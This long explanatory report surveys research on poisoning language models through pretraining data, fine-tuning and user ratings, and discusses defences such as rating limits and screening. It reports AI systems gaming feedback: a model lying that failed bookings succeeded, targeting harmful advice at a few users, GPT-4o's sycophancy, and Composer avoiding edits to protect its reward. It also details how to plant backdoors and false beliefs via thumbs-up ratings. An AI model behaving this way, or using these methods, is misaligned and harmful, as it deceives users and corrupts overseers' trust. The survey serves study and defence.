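Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn something. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. The larger models generally learned more quickly to answer harmful questions or to express hostility toward a politician.

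Bowen and colleagues had weaker evidence on backdoors. When the poison taught models to write insecure code in a particular year, larger models again seemed to learn faster, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.129 after five passes through the data). In the Gemma 2 family, larger models were more resistant. They suggest that the overall trend may arise because larger models learn better from few examples or because fine-tuning strips their safety training more easily. They tested no poison rate below 0.5%, which is about 3,000 times the rate used for Souly's 13-billion-parameter model.

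More recently, Hu and colleagues trained coding agents of three sizes, each on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, so the number and share of poisoned documents were the same for all three. When the trigger was a company's name in a file path, the attack's average success rate rose with model size, from 13% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters to 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts worked. Results for the middle size ranged from 24% to 84% depending on the random seed.

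If larger models do learn backdoors faster, this could offset some of the dilution in Souly's main experiment. That would do little to reassure developers, since real models and their datasets also tend to grow together.

### When clean data helps the attacker

Adding clean data sometimes makes a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, which reduced the poisoned share to less than 5%. Another copy, fine-tuned on the combined set, answered 72% of questions in German when the name appeared and none when it didn't.

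They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the model's tendency to use German is

a × (1 if the task is to write numbers, otherwise 0) + b × (1 if the name appears, otherwise 0).

In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so the data determines only a + b, the sum of the task's effect (a) and the name's effect (b). The German could become linked to the task, the name or both, and Clarke and colleagues argue that training favours the task. The test questions did not involve lists of numbers, so no German appeared. The clean lists had the same task without any tendency towards German, which pushes a towards zero and leaves the name, which can appear in any question, as the explanation.

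The number lists work only when the two models share the same starting weights, so most outsiders can't use them. But Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect with plain text. They fine-tuned a model on 600 examples of obsolete bird names, again tied to a user's name, and 8% of its answers to that user sounded like they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names raised this to 72%. Clean data couldn't make up for having too few poisoned examples, though. In a second model, with the total amount of data held constant, 600 poisoned examples produced the old-fashioned style in 77% of answers, but 100 produced it in only 8%.

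The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format, and unrelated data weakened it. All these tests used fine-tuning or a small image classifier, so they don't show that clean web text strengthens a backdoor in pretraining. They do show that a developer could check a suspicious dataset by training a test model on it alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing that dataset with clean examples.

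They also suggest another way to read the Llama results. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues had added a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. This gave the model a clear contrast to learn from. An attacker who could add only poisoned examples would have to rely on the developer's own safety data for that contrast.

### Harder backdoors need more poison

The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) looked at a more complicated one, in which an agent does its normal work but adds a hidden harmful action. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750. The share did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored agents also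 misbehaved without the trigger. The attacker in this study publishes the model and controls all its fine-tuning data, so the threshold is weak evidence of how many examples an outsider would need.

The choice of poisoned examples can matter as much as their number. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with three backdoors. For each one, they kept the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples the same, and changed only which examples they poisoned. Attack success rates ranged from 3% to 80%. Some examples seem to duplicate each other's effect, while others work better together, so the examples that are strongest individually don't necessarily make the strongest set.

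Muhamed and colleagues found effective sets of poison by fine-tuning and testing a model a few hundred times, then training a second model to predict which other sets would work. An outsider can't do this with a company's unreleased model and would have to hope that results from a substitute model also applied to it. A developer who tests safety with randomly chosen poison may badly underestimate the worst case.

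Hu and colleagues present the most direct challenge to the figure of 250 documents. They poisoned pretraining data to make an agent run a harmful command, then put their models through full post-training on clean data. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed completely at all three model sizes. The table gives results for a trigger made of unusual characters, with each model trained on about 25 tokens per parameter.

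| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0% | not tested | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |

A prompt again counts as a success in these percentages if at least one of 32 attempts worked, which makes the attack look more effective. In the 4-billion-parameter model with 2,500 documents, only 0.07% of individual attempts succeeded.

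With 50,000 poisoned documents, the middle model was far more vulnerable than the other two. If the poison count alone decided success, all three would have been about equally vulnerable. The difference may be mostly noise, because each figure comes from a single training run and other runs in the study varied widely between seeds. The table is therefore not enough to tell whether count or share matters more for this kind of attack. It does show that a few hundred or even a few thousand poisoned documents may have almost no effect.

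The two studies aren't directly comparable. Hu and colleagues' figures imply about 200 tokens per document, so 2,500 of their documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than 250 of Souly's did. Hu's attack still hardly worked, but the behaviour was harder to learn and the models had been through post-training, unlike Souly's pretrained models. When Souly and colleagues tried a simplified form of safety training on the German backdoor, it removed most of the effect.

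### Damage and beliefs

The case for counting documents is strongest for backdoors. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces opposition from all the clean data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, the rise in a model's perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law:

relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the poison rate by tokens, and C and a are constants for a given model size and stage of training.

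A simple argument gives a = 2. A fully trained model is at a minimum of its error, so a small change to its weights increases the error in proportion to the square of the change. A small share of poison, ε, changes the weights in proportion to ε, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents in the experiments weren't whole numbers, and the proposed explanation is that real data contains rare, extreme examples with a large influence on training. The theory is about the share of poison, but the experiments can't separate the effect of the share from that of the count, because the models in each comparison trained on the same number of tokens and the two rose together.

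In the backdoor experiments, 250 poisoned documents did no visible damage to ordinary output, as one would expect if general damage depends on their share of the training data.

Belief poisoning may depend on the share too, because clean data usually contains other text about the same subject. In the smallest model Graf and colleagues trained, the preference for the planted company rose by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of tokens were poisoned, and by 18.6 points when 0.1% were. Testing whether the count or the share caused the larger increase would require a fixed number of planted comments and increasing amounts of clean text.

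### Getting 250 documents into the data

The UK AI Security Institute, in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, suggested that poisoning may be easier than people had believed. Writing 250 documents is easy, but Souly and colleagues put theirs straight into the training data, so the documents didn't have to get past a crawler or a quality filter. A filter would probably reject a page that is mostly gibberish.

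If 0.13% of attempts on randomly chosen web pages end up in the training data, as Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 comments. Someone who knew which pages a developer would use could do it with far fewer attempts. The comments in Graf's study were much shorter than Souly's documents.

Anthropic similarly argues in its account of the study that attackers were already limited mainly by whether they could get material into a dataset, not by how much they could write. Someone who was sure of getting one page in, it says, could make that page longer. The experiments didn't test whether one very long page would work as well as 250 shorter ones.

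If 250 poisoned documents are enough at any dataset size, developers have to filter the poison down to fewer than 250 documents, however large the dataset is. An attacker who gets 25,000 into the raw data can lose 99% of them and still succeed. If the danger depended on the share instead, removing 99% of the poison would make a large dataset very safe.

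## Changing a model with prompts and ratings alone, 2025 to 2026

Users' conversations with a chatbot are already on the company's servers. If the company trains on them, a user's text can enter the training data much more directly than a web page, which a crawler must first collect. But the model writes its own answers, and the user can only rate them thumbs up or thumbs down.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, first posted in July 2025 and later revised, Almog Hilel and colleagues at MIT and IBM used a few hundred ratings to make a small model favour false claims, though the effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The paper challenged two reasons developers had to think that training on user ratings was fairly safe. The first was that one dishonest user should make little difference among many honest ones. The second was earlier research suggesting that preference tuning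 mainly affects a model's tone and style, not its knowledge of facts.

### Rewarding one of two answers

In this attack, the attacker gives a chatbot a false statement about an invented animal and an ordinary statement, and asks it to pick one at random. When it picks the false one, they press thumbs-up. They can also press thumbs-down when it picks the other. The attacker supplies the false statement because the chatbot is unlikely to produce it when asked about the animal directly, which would leave them nothing to reward.

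The company later trains its model on the request, the answer and the rating. The attacker hopes the model will then give the false answer to other people who ask a plain question. In a second version of the attack, the attacker adds a plain question to the end of the request, so that the training example looks more like what those people would type.

The attacker asks for a random choice because a rating has little effect on an answer that the model was certain to give anyway.

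### How a rating changes the model

For most of their experiments, the researchers used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a kind of preference tuning that learns from single ratings instead of pairs of answers. The training program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average, over all the rated answers, of

KTO loss = 1 − σ(f × β × [r(x, y) − z₀(x)]).

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's answer, and f is the rating, which is +1 for thumbs-up and −1 for thumbs-down. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The term r compares the model with a frozen copy from before this round of training:

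r(x, y) = ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the current model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the frozen copy. If training has made an answer more likely, its r is positive. The term z₀(x) is the average of r over the answers the current model would give to x, and it measures how far the model has moved from the copy. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the copy. The researchers set it at 0.1.

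Suppose the model has two possible answers, one true and one false, and gives each half the time. At the start, r and z₀ are both zero, so the loss for a false answer with a thumbs-up is 0.5. If training raises the probability of the false answer to 60%, r becomes ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182, z₀ becomes 0.020, and the loss falls to 0.496. This drop is small, but hundreds of ratings can all push the model in the same direction.

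The size of each push depends on how certain the model already is. Let p be the probability of the false answer and s = ln(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds, which are zero when the two answers are equally likely. Training moves s in proportion to the slope of the loss. At the start, the slope of σ is 1/4, a small change in s changes ln p by (1 − p) times as much, and z₀ is at its minimum and has no slope. The push from one thumbs-up is therefore

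push on s = (β/4) × (1 − p).

If the model is certain to give the false answer, p is 1 and the push is zero. A rare answer gets a strong push from each rating, but the attacker seldom has a chance to rate it. The table shows both effects for β = 0.1, with pushes calculated at the start of training.

| Chance of the false answer | False answers in 1,000 requests | Push from each thumbs-up | Total push |
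|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.02475 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.01250 | 6.25 |
| 99% | 990 | 0.00025 | 0.25 |

An even split gives the attacker about 25 times as much influence as either of the other two cases does. Pressing thumbs-down on every true answer doubles all three totals.

The researchers also tried DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. Its loss is

DPO loss = −ln σ(β × [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]),

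where y₁ is the answer the user preferred, y₂ is the one they rejected, and the other symbols mean the same as before. In the two-answer example, raising the false answer from 50% to 60% lowers this loss from 0.693 to 0.673. The push on s is β/2, or 0.05, however certain the model was. But the attacker can only prefer one answer to the other if the model produces both. Two tries will give one of each half the time when p is 50%, and only about 2% of the time when p is 99%.

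A real model chooses among a vast number of possible answers, and training it on one request also changes how it responds to others. The calculation explains why an even split helps the attacker, but experiments are needed to determine whether the effect also occurs when someone asks a plain question.

### Choosing between a true and a false statement

The researchers tested the attack on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. They imitated honest users with ordinary rated answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Zephyr had already trained on this dataset, so they expected these ratings to have little effect.

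They first measured how much the ratings could teach the model if the attacker could also write its answers. They used 2,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned, and tested the model with questions that each offered one false statement and one ordinary one. The attack counted as successful on a question if the model gave the false statement the higher probability. It succeeded on 97% of questions about two invented animals.

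An attacker limited to prompts and ratings did less well but still had a large effect. With the same amount of poison, the model chose the false statement 51% of the time, up from 5%. Adding a plain question to the end of each request raised this to 65%. The model's score on a short general-knowledge exam stayed around 60%, so a developer relying on such a test would have noticed almost nothing.

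In the next test, they planted false headlines about Apple, the S&P 500, the Federal Reserve and US unemployment. With 2,000 examples and a 10% poisoning rate, the model chose the false headline 80.7% of the time. However, the untrained model had already done so 34% of the time, which the researchers attributed to its small size and tendency to make things up.

They then varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary data, training 240 models for each combination. As in the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues, adding ordinary data weakened the attack only a little. With 1,000 poisoned examples, the success rate was 85% with 2,000 ordinary examples and 73% with 10,000. The ordinary ratings were about other subjects, so they did little to counteract the false headlines.

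The revised paper reports that the attack's success rate stayed at 73% with only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones. This is the most striking figure for an attacker working alone, but the first version gave the same rate for 1,000 poisoned examples. Both figures could be right if the effect levels off early, but the first version also reports that the attack kept improving as the researchers added more poisoned examples. The result for 100 examples therefore needs confirming.

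The third target was code. The attacker rewarded programs that connected to a financial website without checking that the site was genuine, which would let someone intercept the traffic. After training, the model preferred the insecure code in 53% of cases, up from 0% to 3%, and wrote insecure code in 60% of open coding tasks. The first version of the paper is inconsistent about the number of poisoned examples. Its main text gives 5,000 examples with 40% poisoned, or 2,000 poisoned examples, while a caption gives 2,000 examples with 10% poisoned, or 200, as in the other tests. If the main text is right, the code attack used ten times as many poisoned examples as the attack with invented animals.

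### Answers in the model's own words

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. When the researchers instead asked open questions, such as what the invented animal was, the model usually did not repeat the planted facts. The success rate reached 16% only when 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned. An attacker would have to supply all 5,000 of those ratings, and most users would still not see the planted facts.

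GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged these answers. It gave each one a score for repeating the planted claim and another for showing subtler signs of it, and the researchers combined them:

poison score = 0.7 × explicit score + 0.3 × subtle score.

An answer counted as poisoned if it scored at least 0.4. Subtle signs could add at most 0.3, so an answer had to repeat at least part of the claim to count. This is a reasonable test of whether the model would mislead someone, although it leaves out answers that were only slightly slanted.

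For the open questions, the researchers also had to use a learning rate one-fifth as high and go through the data three times instead of once, to prevent what they call "model collapse". So the models that did so well for the attacker on multiple-choice questions were trained differently from the ones that had to write answers. The higher learning rate may have damaged the model's writing in ways that a multiple-choice exam couldn't reveal.

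The two kinds of test also measure different things. Preference tuning can reverse the order of two unlikely answers without making the preferred one likely. For example, a model that gives a false sentence a probability of one in a million and a true sentence one in two million selects the false one on a multiple-choice question, but it will hardly ever write either.

This may also help explain why the attack had a much smaller effect with DPO. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two answers, so training can reduce it by making the rejected answer less likely, even if the preferred answer doesn't become more likely. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) gives the same possible explanation for a similar result. In that study, 10% of the DPO training pairs were poisoned to make two models negative about AI whenever it came up. Both models learned to prefer the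 negative answer on nearly all the poisoned pairs. But on new prompts, one model expressed the negative view in 30% of its answers and the other in only 7%, even though the attacker had both written the answers and chosen between them.

The revised *LLM Hypnosis* says in its abstract that the effects persist under both KTO and DPO, so the weakness is not specific to one loss function. This is true, but the effects differ in strength between the two methods, which matters a great deal to an attacker who doesn't know which one a company uses. The abstract also says that preference tuning can make "durable knowledge-level updates" to a model. That is hard to reconcile with the results on open questions, at least for the invented facts, because a model that has learned a fact should be able to bring it up when asked.

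The insecure code is a more worrying result, since it did appear in open tasks. A request for code to contact a website leaves the model fewer choices than a question about what an animal is, and the flaw was a single setting that could fit into almost any answer. The poisoned requests also closely resembled ordinary coding requests. But the researchers tested only one flaw in one model, so it isn't clear how many other coding habits an attacker could change this way.

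### Whether one user is enough

The researchers describe the attacker as a single user, and one person could produce the 200 poisoned ratings in the main experiments. But they assembled the training records with a script instead of having someone chat with a deployed model. They assumed that the model would comply with the requests and that the company would train on every poisoned rating. Another model might refuse to choose, pick the true statement nearly every time, or add a comment that the false statement is untrue.

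A company may train on only a small sample of what users send, as with the prompts in the study by Chen and colleagues. If it picks 10,000 ratings at random from a million, an attacker would have to submit about 10,000 ratings to get 100 selected.

Most people never rate anything, so each person who does has more influence. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), users gave a thumbs rating to only 0.6% of interactions in a dataset from a tool for software developers. An attacker who rated every answer would supply about 170 times as many ratings per interaction as the average user of that tool.

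*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is Meta's unusually detailed account of training on real reactions, in this case the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in the Meta AI chatbot. Users gave a Love to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers built a dataset of one million examples and raised the proportion with a Love to 10%, so a message with a Love was about 110 times as likely to be included as one without.

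That selection would help an attacker, who would need 1,000 Loves in the dataset to supply 1% of its 100,000. If Meta used every Love it had collected, one determined person could give that many. If it picked the Loves from a pool ten times as large, the attacker would need to give about 10,000. Han and colleagues also did little filtering and kept adversarial examples. Users seldom reward a chatbot for refusing a request, which creates a bias against refusals. The researchers had tried removing unsafe examples, but this barely reduced the bias.

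The next stage would make the attack harder. Meta used the reactions to train a reward model, which then scored new answers, whereas the KTO experiments trained directly on the answers that users had rated. For each training prompt, the chatbot produced four answers, and the training program reinforced the best one. This could reinforce a planted claim only if one of the four answers contained it. That might happen if Meta reused the attacker's own request as a training prompt, but it would be unlikely with an ordinary question about an obscure subject. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, also influenced the training.

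The changes Meta saw were mostly in tone. In a live test, the version with the strongest emphasis on Loves received 28% more of them than the baseline. Its answers were more cheerful, and the share containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because people often give a Love at the end of a friendly conversation. User reactions can therefore change the habits of a 70-billion-parameter model in ways its developers don't want. But this habit came from a pattern in many users' reactions, and the experiment didn't test whether one person could plant a fact.

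OpenAI also combines ratings with other signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. OpenAI soon withdrew the update because the model had become too eager to please. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, has experts try the model, and gives it to a small number of users. Those checks failed to stop this update, even though it affected conversations on all sorts of subjects. A false claim about one company or a flaw in one kind of code would be much harder to notice, since most testers would never ask about it.

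The attack also works only if training in an unusual context changes the model's ordinary answers, and some evidence suggests this happens in commercial models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models came to mention goblins and similar creatures too often. The company had rewarded the models for a playful style under an optional "Nerdy" personality, and had unknowingly given higher rewards to answers that mentioned such creatures. It applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of goblins and gremlins increased under that personality, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

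OpenAI suspects that later training reinforced the habit, especially when the company reused the models' answers as training examples. The reward came from the company's own training, not users, and the goblin habit is a matter of style. But the episode weakens the argument that feedback on an odd request will affect only similar requests.

This evidence doesn't support the claim that any single user can change what a large commercial chatbot tells everyone. An attacker would have the best chance against a company that trains directly on a small set of ratings, ignores who gave them when selecting them, and tests only the model's general abilities. A small company fine-tuning an open model on its own customers' feedback might come close to that. Nobody outside the companies that run the largest products knows how many ratings from one account end up in training.

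### Limiting and screening ratings

The MIT and IBM researchers did not test any defences. They contacted major providers about the attack and acknowledged that the providers' internal filters might already stop it.

The simplest precaution is to limit how many ratings each person can contribute. Suppose again that a company picks 10,000 ratings from a million, but accepts no more than 20 from any one account. An attacker who needs to submit 10,000 ratings would then need 500 accounts. Bursztein recommended a similar limit for Gmail's spam reports, after attackers had shown they were willing to use many accounts. A limit therefore works best when accounts are expensive or hard to create, as with paid subscriptions. The company would lose some data from its most active users, but the ratings would probably be more representative.

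A company could also discard a rating when the user had dictated the answer. The attack depends on this step, because a model can't repeat an invented fact until the user has supplied it. Software could check whether the rated answer closely matches something earlier in the conversation. It could also ask the model the same question without the user's instructions, and ignore the rating if the model would almost never give that answer.

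Both checks would sometimes discard honest ratings, because people often ask a chatbot to correct pasted text or choose between two titles, and their ratings may be useful. An attacker could also reword the claim or spread it over several messages, so the software would have to compare meanings and look at the whole conversation. Insecure code would be harder to screen out, since the model can already write it and a programmer may have a good reason to switch off a security check on a test machine.

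Another approach is to judge people by their whole record of ratings. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, compared this with judging each rating separately. They trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using labels from simulated users. Half of these users were "trolls", who in the main test gave the wrong label 80% of the time. To find the trolls, the researchers trained models on part of the data and used these models to predict the labels in the rest. They then removed individual labels that disagreed with the predictions, removed everything from users whose labels disagreed too often, or did both.

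The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong. The last column is for trolls who submitted only subtly unsafe messages and always labelled them safe.

| Screening method | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with trolls who submit only subtle messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 12% | 28% |
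| Remove all troll data, with perfect knowledge | 8% | 5% |

Combining the two methods worked well against ordinary trolls, but against subtler ones all three methods in the table made the classifier worse than no screening. Ju and colleagues think this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. An attacker who plants claims about an obscure subject could benefit from the same gap, because no honest user will have rated answers about it. The attacker could also build a good record by rating hundreds of ordinary answers honestly. The experiment used only 200 messages at a time and a far higher proportion of trolls than a popular chatbot is likely to have, so the error rates themselves don't carry over to preference tuning.

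Some researchers have tried to make the training method itself less sensitive to bad ratings. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO designed for attackers who can reverse a limited number of preferences. It also cites a proof by Nika and others that an attacker who adds new preference data may need a lot of it to corrupt this kind of training. That is encouraging because a chatbot user can add data but can't reverse labels in the company's existing dataset. A developer would still have to decide how many bad ratings to guard against without knowing how many there are.

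Companies can also have trusted raters check a random sample of the data. Even a small sample has a good chance of including something from the attack. If a dataset contains 100 poisoned ratings and the trusted raters check 5% of it, the chance that they see none of the poisoned ones is about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Once they find one, they can search for others from the same account or on the same subject.

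But whether the experts would recognise it depends on what the company asks them to judge. The attacker asked the model to pick one of two statements, and it did, so a rater checking only whether the model had followed its instructions would find nothing wrong. To notice the problem, the rater has to consider whether the answer would be true and safe if the model gave it to somebody else, which takes longer and may require knowledge of the subject.

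Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, found a way to make better use of a small amount of expert feedback. An influence function estimates how a model's performance on a trusted set of examples would change if one training example counted for a little more or less. Calculating this for language models normally takes a great deal of computation, so they devised an approximation that takes less. They used it to detect common biases among raters and to help raters judge more like experts.

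They were not trying to catch deliberate poisoning, and the method would probably work best on an attack that affects many kinds of answers. For a narrow attack, it has the same weakness as the test Nelson and colleagues designed for spam filters. If the trusted examples include nothing about the attacker's chosen subject, a poisoned rating may appear harmless. An expert who reads the rating itself could still spot the false claim.

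## Models retrained again and again on user data, 2025 to 2026

*LLM Hypnosis* tested a model after a single round of training on poisoned ratings. A company that keeps retraining a deployed model on its users' chats gives an attacker another chance with every update. Spam filters and network monitors in the 2000s were already retrained this way, a practice called continual learning. How closely current AI products fit this pattern depends on whose conversations companies collect and how often they train new versions on them.

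### Whose chats companies use

Barrett (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbot companies train on consumers' conversations by default. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* set out each company's rules. Microsoft, the code-hosting service GitHub and xAI (2025), which makes the chatbot Grok, publish similar rules.

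| Company | Product | Does it train on personal users' chats? | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, Codex | Yes, unless the user opts out | Temporary chats; business and API data by default |
| Google | Gemini | Yes, while the Keep Activity setting is on | Temporary chats; Workspace customers' data without permission |
| Anthropic | Claude | If the user allows it | Incognito chats; business and API accounts have separate terms |
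| Microsoft | Copilot | Yes, unless the user opts out | Signed-out users, under-18s, organisations' accounts, six countries |
| xAI | Grok | Yes, unless the user opts out | Private chats; business customers |
| GitHub | GitHub Copilot | Yes on personal plans, unless the user opts out | Business and Enterprise plans |

The Microsoft and xAI rules date from 2025 and the others from 2026. Google's Keep Activity setting is on by default for adults, according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), a review of the company's help pages. PolitiFact reported in late 2025 that people who use Meta's chatbot can't opt out.

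An opt-out protects a user's privacy but doesn't stop an attacker, who can leave training switched on. Some exclusions do more to hinder attackers. Microsoft doesn't train on chats from people who haven't signed in, so an attacker needs accounts, which the company can count and block. In some regions, xAI may keep signed-out users' chats anonymously and gives those users no way to opt out, which might let an attacker contribute training data without an account.

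When a user rates an answer, the company may collect or train on chats it would otherwise leave out. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. When a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats.

GitHub gives Copilot users an unusual amount of influence over training. It built its first Copilot models from public data and hand-written code samples, and later added data from Microsoft employees' use of the product. On 24 April 2026 it began including data from members of the public on personal plans. GitHub says this data can include outputs that users have accepted or modified. If the company trains on the modified version, an attacker can write the answer as well as the prompt, which the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* couldn't do.

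Users can't tell from these rules how many chats a company selects or how it filters them. The social network X may pass public posts and Grok chats to xAI for training, and it warns that opting out won't stop a deployed model from learning through normal use. X doesn't say whether this learning changes the model's weights.

Most developers update their models fairly slowly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after it launched in ChatGPT, and each involved new post-training.

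### Coding models that learn from accepted suggestions

Cursor, an AI code editor, has described two models that learn from users much faster. The first, Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor uses programmers' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions as the reward for reinforcement learning.

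In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept,

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion is worthwhile only if the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%. Cursor takes up to two hours to release an updated model and collect the user reactions for the next training step. A model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and the share that users accepted rose by 28%.

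If requests arrive evenly through the day, Cursor receives about 33 million in two hours. An attacker whose script made one request a second would supply 7,200 of them, or 0.02%, but might supply most of the requests involving an obscure software library. The attacker can only reward suggestions that the model makes, though they could write the surrounding code to make a bad suggestion more likely.

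*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on user interactions. Cursor turns billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the result and releases it, in a cycle of about five hours. In a live test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

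The reward is so noisy that training needs large batches of data to make any progress, which should also limit the influence of most individual attackers. But Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A model that learned from one company's staff would have far fewer contributors, so a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen account would have much more influence. Small teams can already try this kind of training with the open-source software described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*.

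Composer also learned unwanted behavior without any attacker. Cursor based part of the model's reward on the edits it made, and the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits had begun to fall, and they changed the reward.

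### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 is evidence that ordinary users' ratings can help change a model in public use. The update made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

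The ratings were therefore probably one of several causes, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated their effects. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's test of the update on a small group of users failed because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the model. The test could show that users liked the answers but not whether their ratings were a sound guide, and an attacker could exploit the same weakness. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had reacted well.

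### A model that learned to target 2% of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated repeated retraining on user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model. In each round, the model answered simulated users, and a second language model rated the conversations as those users might. The researchers then trained the chat model on the best- and worst-rated conversations using KTO, the method from the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, and used the updated model in the next round.

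They tested four kinds of conversation. In one, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, so the model could get a good rating by claiming that the booking had succeeded. Within a few rounds the model learned what earned good ratings in each setting and acted on it, and its behaviour grew more extreme as training went on. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

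The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave harmful advice only to them. The other 98% rewarded good advice, but this didn't correct the behaviour because the model could tell the two groups apart. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor that no attacker planted, with the user's character as the trigger.

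The 2% is a share of users who were all discussing harmful urges with a therapy chatbot, and would be a far smaller share of a general assistant's users. The researchers also wrote the instructions that determined the simulated users' ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such advice.

Neither adding safety examples to the training data nor using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked reliably. Safety examples improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering helped in some settings. But when it was used in the booking experiment, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead. In the therapy conversations, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline examples that the filter had let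 through.

Williams and colleagues mention deliberate poisoning as one reason for misleading feedback, but they didn't simulate it. Their results suggest that a small group of accounts with a shared feature could teach a model to treat other users with that feature differently. An attacker would benefit only if the intended victims also had the feature, which might be a language, an employer or a rarely used piece of software.

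### What an attacker gains from frequent updates

Cursor could release 144 versions of Composer in 30 days at one version every five hours. An attacker could ask the same questions after each update and drop methods that weren't working, whereas someone who plants false web pages may wait months to see a single result. The attacker would have to ask many times, though, because a model's answers vary by chance and other users' data also changes the model.

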